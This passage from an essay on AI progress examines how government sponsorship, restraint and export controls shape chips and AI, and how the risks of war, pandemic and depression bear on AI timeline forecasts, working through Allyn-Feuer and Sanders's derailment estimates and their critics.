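Alberto Mingardi argues in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that public funding at some point in a technology's history doesn't make the state an entrepreneur. Much of that money was military spending, and officials neither planned nor foresaw the consumer products that resulted. He also objects that Mazzucato doesn't establish what private investors would have done with the same resources.

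The history of the chip supports part of each argument. NASA and the Air Force took a risk that IBM refused, as Mazzucato would expect. But the armed services had put their research money into rival approaches, and Slomovic considers the civilian benefits of military chip spending a lucky by-product. Mingardi's criticism fits TSMC less well, because Taiwan's government set out to create a commercial chip industry and succeeded. Mazzucato seems right that governments sometimes take useful risks, but a list of successes can't show how often such risks fail.

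The recent American deals resemble her proposal for public shareholdings. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counted 43 agreements across all industries, worth $29.9 billion, between the start of 2025 and July 2026, according to Mediafax. Taxpayers may profit from them, but a government that owns part of a chip company also has a financial reason to protect it from competitors or to avoid regulating it strictly.

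### The vulnerable world argument

So far government has appeared mostly as a sponsor of computing. A weak state would sponsor less, but it would also be less able to restrain a technology that people considered dangerous. Its weakness would therefore slow computing only if the lost sponsorship mattered more than the lost restraint.

Bostrom argues for more restraint in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Physicists in the 1930s couldn't have known that this was impossible.

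Bostrom's argument rests on three features of the present world. Governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone opposes. Countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary enough that someone would probably use a terrible weapon. Bostrom hypothesizes, but doesn't claim to have proved, that if technology keeps advancing under these conditions, devastation eventually becomes extremely likely.

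Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it each year. The chance that at least one does is 63% a year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance falls to about 1% a year, but it is still about 63% over a century. Bostrom therefore discusses an extreme remedy in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and computers alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He also considers much stronger global governance.

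A government with such powers could abuse them, and Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help a tyrant stay in power. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian states changed partly because their leaders died and their people could see better lives abroad. He added that a world government with good surveillance would have no foreign rivals and might choose successors more carefully, so its rule could last indefinitely.

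This objection also weakens Bostrom's case against a permanent halt in computing, which relied partly on how hard it would be to make everyone give up advanced technology. A stable world government that watched everyone could force them to give it up. Too much state capacity could therefore cause a permanent halt, as could too little, though a government that relied on computers for surveillance would have a strong reason to keep making them.

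Stronger governance seems worth its risks only if it reduces the danger from technology more than it increases the danger of lasting tyranny. Nobody can estimate either effect well. Narrower controls, such as limits on a few materials or machines, are easier to defend because they require much less surveillance.

### Limits on chips and AI in 2025 and 2026

Export controls are the clearest test of narrow restraint. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from shipping EUV machines there. The Dutch restriction is fairly easy to enforce because ASML has no competitors and has to send its own engineers to install the machines, which weigh about 180 tonnes each.

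Chips are much easier to hide. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They noted that the American export control agency had only one officer for all of Southeast Asia, a major smuggling route. Even one of the world's most capable governments can fail to enforce a rule if it doesn't employ enough inspectors.

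Enforcement also depends on what leaders want, and the United States has loosened its chip controls by choice rather than for lack of capacity. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip that earlier rules had blocked, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese computing, but their long-term global effect is less clear. They give China a strong reason to develop its own machines and materials. That duplicates research, which slows progress in peacetime, but a second complete supply chain could help computing survive a war that destroyed the first.

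The European Union has wider powers over AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers well, it needs staff who can judge a model's risks and a market that companies don't want to lose. But it can't stop a company in California from training a model that isn't offered in Europe.

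Controlling electricity is a simpler way to restrain computing. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause needs little technical knowledge of AI, and operators of large data centres can't easily hide their demand for power. However, developers can move to another state or, as xAI did in Memphis, install their own generators. Unless many places do the same, a pause in one state will probably delay some projects and move others.

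The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but the appointment doesn't make the accord legally binding.

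Some AI companies have asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and his company called for mandatory national regulation. Their wish for government involvement is understandable, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. A government can permit such an agreement, check that companies comply and punish those that don't.

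Their requests still deserve some suspicion, because established companies can benefit from rules that are expensive for new competitors. A national limit would also have less effect on companies abroad. Even so, officials can subsidise a few willing companies but have to enforce a limit on every unwilling one, so restraining AI on purpose takes at least as much state capacity as subsidising it.

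### What progress needed from governments

All the successful programmes took place in countries that already had order, reliable power and enforceable contracts, so these cases can't show how chipmaking would do without them. But no company in these histories provided these conditions for itself on a large scale, and chipmakers could hardly have operated if the government had stopped providing them.

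Training and long-term research also look difficult to replace. SAGE's programmers and ITRI's engineers were valuable to companies that hadn't paid to train them, so private firms would probably have trained fewer. AT&T's laboratories show that a government doesn't have to do this work itself, but whoever does it needs secure funding and a reason to wait many years for results.

The other kinds of support mostly changed how fast or where progress happened. Military orders probably brought the chip industry forward by a few years, and the VLSI project helped Japanese firms catch up sooner. The founding of TSMC, the CHIPS Act and the 1986 trade agreement mainly affected where companies made chips. Export controls have had some effect on both speed and location.

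Government purchases of chips could matter much more after a civilisational collapse than they did in 1962. Private buyers would have little reason to support the first crude factory while salvaged chips lasted, and by the time those ran out, many of the people who knew how to make chips might be dead. A government that could plan ahead and afford to pay might keep such a factory open for decades, much as American agencies supported chipmakers for a few years by buying chips that almost nobody else wanted.

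## Forecasts of war and collapse as interruptions to AI

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach some level has to decide how to treat the chance that a war or a collapse comes first. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed societal collapse among the things that could slow AI, alongside an end to Moore's law and a shortage of easy discoveries, but didn't estimate how likely collapse was.

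Other forecasters set the possibility aside. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. The assumption makes sense for estimating how hard the technical problem is, but it means that 2050 isn't a prediction of when such AI will exist. A respondent who gave a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption, and who also saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would stop progress before then, should have put the overall chance by that date at 40%.

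One of the most detailed forecasts of 2026 makes a similar assumption. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now states that its dates apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for other slowdowns, but they admit that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed the opposite. They give government intervention as an example of a slowdown. A war that cut off the supply of chips would also break the condition.

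People who extrapolate trends often leave out war without mentioning it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a sudden break. Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, so they should in principle allow for a war. Their median forecast in early 2026 was about 2033, but that date doesn't show how much they allowed for one.

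### A 40% chance of derailment

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a contest essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), gives the most explicit numerical estimates of these interruptions. They split the question of whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 into ten conditions, and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had come true. Three of the conditions concern disasters.

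| Disaster | Chance of avoiding derailment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and 75% chance that such a war pushes AI past the deadline |
| Pandemic | 90% | 5% risk of derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% by an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | One depression every 200 years, or about 10% in 20 years, and half of them cause enough delay |

Multiplying the three chances gives about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one disaster makes AI miss the deadline.

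Most of the war risk comes from Taiwan. Even if China took the island quickly and without bloodshed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the supply of AI chips to fall drastically for years. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said an invasion would leave the company's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Workers might also refuse to run the fabs, someone might sabotage them, or sanctions might keep their chips from foreign buyers.

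A wider war could destroy data centres and power plants, block shipping and scare off investors. It could also kill or conscript researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco and London. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers at 10%, and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 70%.

Their final figure for war depends partly on judgement. They started from roughly 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, which combine to 37% if the two are independent. They then raised the total to 40% because they thought AI progress would itself make war more likely. They describe that adjustment as substantial, but it adds only 3 percentage points, or 10 if every global war would also include a war over Taiwan.

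A pandemic could kill researchers, close borders and leave fabs short of staff. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an estimate that implies an 18% chance that a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza will occur within 20 years, though they expect most such pandemics not to delay AI. A depression would mainly reduce investment. During the Great Depression, American patent applications fell by more than 40% and didn't regain their peak until the 1960s.

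All these figures depend on a deadline, so a three-year delay would count as derailment if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2041. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeated the exercise for 2100, they raised the chances of avoiding derailment to 90% for war, 95% for pandemics and 98% for depressions, or 84% for avoiding all three. They reasoned that a war could delay AI by decades and it could still arrive by 2100. Their original 30% chance of derailment by war is therefore mostly a forecast of delay, rather than of regression or a permanent halt.

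### Objections to the estimate

Critics in online discussions argued that the essay overstates the risk from a war over Taiwan. One of the essay's other conditions is a massive increase in chip production. If that happened, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the world's chips, and losing its output would matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this and said they might have relied too heavily on where chips come from today.

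New fabs are spreading chip production beyond Taiwan only slowly, so they matter most if advanced AI arrives late. If it arrives around 2030, a war over Taiwan could still remove much of the chip supply it needs.

The critics also objected that if all the technical conditions are met by 2043, they will probably be met only shortly before then, leaving little time for a war to interfere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they meant a disaster at any time before 2043, in a world that would otherwise have met the deadline. That is coherent, but it fits poorly with their claim that powerful AI would provoke war, since such AI would exist for only part of the period. That part could still last several years, because they expect expensive or unreliable AGI to appear well before transformative AGI.

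Some unlikely events could also speed AI up. One critic gave a 5% chance each to an international race, an investment boom and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. Including these raised the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including them was reasonable. The Second World War probably sped up computing, and a future conflict might do the same for AI if it led governments to spend heavily on AI without destroying the fabs.

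### The wider forecast in 2026

The 0.4% is the product of all ten conditions, and it now looks much too low. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Later in 2026, the group estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario.

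The essay's weakest part seems to be its estimate of how much computing power AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on the human brain, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. An H100 chip does about 10^15, so matching one brain would take 100,000 to a million of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for a wide margin of error but still gave only a 16% chance that AI would do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic, and one running copy needs far fewer than 100,000 chips.

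However, coding is much easier to automate than nearly all valuable work, including jobs that need cheap and reliable robots. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Someone could reasonably doubt that AI will meet the essay's definition by 2043, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes odds of one in 250 hard to defend.

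### Fewer years at risk

If AI arrives sooner, a war has less time to come first. Suppose the risk R over 20 years is the same in every year. The risk over t years is then

risk = 1 − (1 − R)^(t/20)

| Years until advanced AI | Derailment by war | Derailment by war, pandemic or depression |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the same point, advising anyone who expects transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce their figures substantially.

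Over the next few years, the risks of war and collapse matter much less than uncertainty about AI itself. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if nothing slows AI down. A 7% risk of a disaster that would certainly prevent it lowers this to about 56%.

A war shortly before that date might not prevent it. If the fighting spared the data centres, companies that couldn't buy new chips could still improve their software on the ones they had. AI could therefore keep progressing for a while after hardware stopped improving.

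### Why the risk may not be even

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the risk of war will rise as AI begins to automate scientific research. He starts from political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational governments fight even though a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off.

One obstacle to a deal is that governments can't always make believable promises. Suppose one country is about to develop weapons that would let it dominate every other. It could promise not to use them, but its rivals couldn't punish it for breaking its word, so one of them might decide to attack while it still could. Secrecy is another obstacle, and rapid progress would give each side more to hide. If two governments hide what they can do, both may think they are stronger and refuse to give way.

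Cotton-Barratt adds that leaders might misunderstand technology that changes every few months. AI might eventually help governments inspect one another's weapons and negotiate, but he expects the danger to rise before such tools are good enough for governments to trust.

He doesn't forecast a particular level of risk, but he notes that even someone who thought AI equally likely to raise or lower the yearly risk tenfold should be alarmed. If the risk of nuclear war is normally 0.5% a year, the chance over three years is about 1.5%. With equal chances of a tenfold rise or fall, it is about 7%.

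History provides some evidence against his argument. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and neither it nor the Soviet Union went to war to protect or break that monopoly. But the United States had too few bombs to disarm the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had less to fear than the rivals he imagines. His argument still seems good enough to reject the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the years. If rapid AI progress tripled the yearly risk of derailment by war, the risk over three years would be about 15% instead of 5%.

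Cotton-Barratt thinks a nuclear war would set back the world economy without erasing most technological progress, and that frightened survivors would then rush to build powerful AI. He mentions this only in a footnote and doesn't discuss whether the survivors could still make the chips they would need.

A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that fighting could begin before either side takes AGI seriously. It cites China's new landing barges and its military exercises with civilian ferries.

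Metaculus forecasts from May 2023 fit this view. They gave a 5% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, which makes the late 2020s the most dangerous period. The forecasts imply that if China hadn't invaded by 2025, the risk would be about 16% for any three-year period between then and 2030. Even if only three-quarters of invasions delayed AI, the risk of derailment over those three years would be 12%.

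### How far to trust forecasts of war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected most of the forecasts below. The forecasts are several years old, so they are better evidence of how much forecasters disagree than of the risk in late 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| Event | Chance | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% | July 2021 | Median of six superforecasters |
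| War between great powers by 2043 | 45% | October 2022 | Metaculus users |
| Nuclear war that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | 2% | October 2022 | Median of about 30 superforecasters and experts |
| Nuclear detonation, other than a test, before 2035 | 31% | May 2023 | Metaculus users |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2035 | 40% | May 2023 | 264 Metaculus users |

The six superforecasters also gave a 75% chance that the United States would respond to an invasion by trying to sink Chinese ships. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis*, an undated forum post, cites a Metaculus figure of 65% for an American military response and describes a blockade as much more likely than an invasion.

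Some of the older forecasts have expired. The superforecasters' five-year forecast period ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan. Russia also didn't use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety had put the chance of its doing so within a year at 16%, and six weeks later Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, put it at 5%.

This outcome is very weak evidence about which of them was right. Samotsvety gave peace a probability of 84% and Good Judgment gave it 95%, so the result favours Good Judgment by a factor of only 1.13. Favouring Good Judgment by ten to one would take about 19 independent pairs of forecasts like these, all ending in peace. Forecasters can build a good record much more quickly on elections and prices, but Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

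Betting markets don't give reliable estimates of the risk of nuclear war. If a market puts the chance of nuclear war within a year at 5%, a trader who thinks it is nearly zero has to stake 95 cents to win 5. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the trader could earn roughly as much by lending the money safely, so the price may stay too high. But few people would bet on a global nuclear war when they might not live to collect, which could keep the price too low.

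The 71% estimate at the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for a Taiwan war over 15 years is especially unreliable. In a series of polls, about 8% of international relations experts predicted a conflict within the next year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated that share as the yearly probability. But if every expert had thought the chance was 20%, none would have predicted a conflict.

The historical record provides a rough check on the nuclear figures. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If we start by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely, those 81 years imply a 3.5% chance of nuclear use in the next three years and about 20% in the next twenty. Many such uses would fall short of a nuclear war between great powers, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10% estimate for such a war seems plausible but perhaps a little high, unless AI makes the coming years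 more dangerous than the past.
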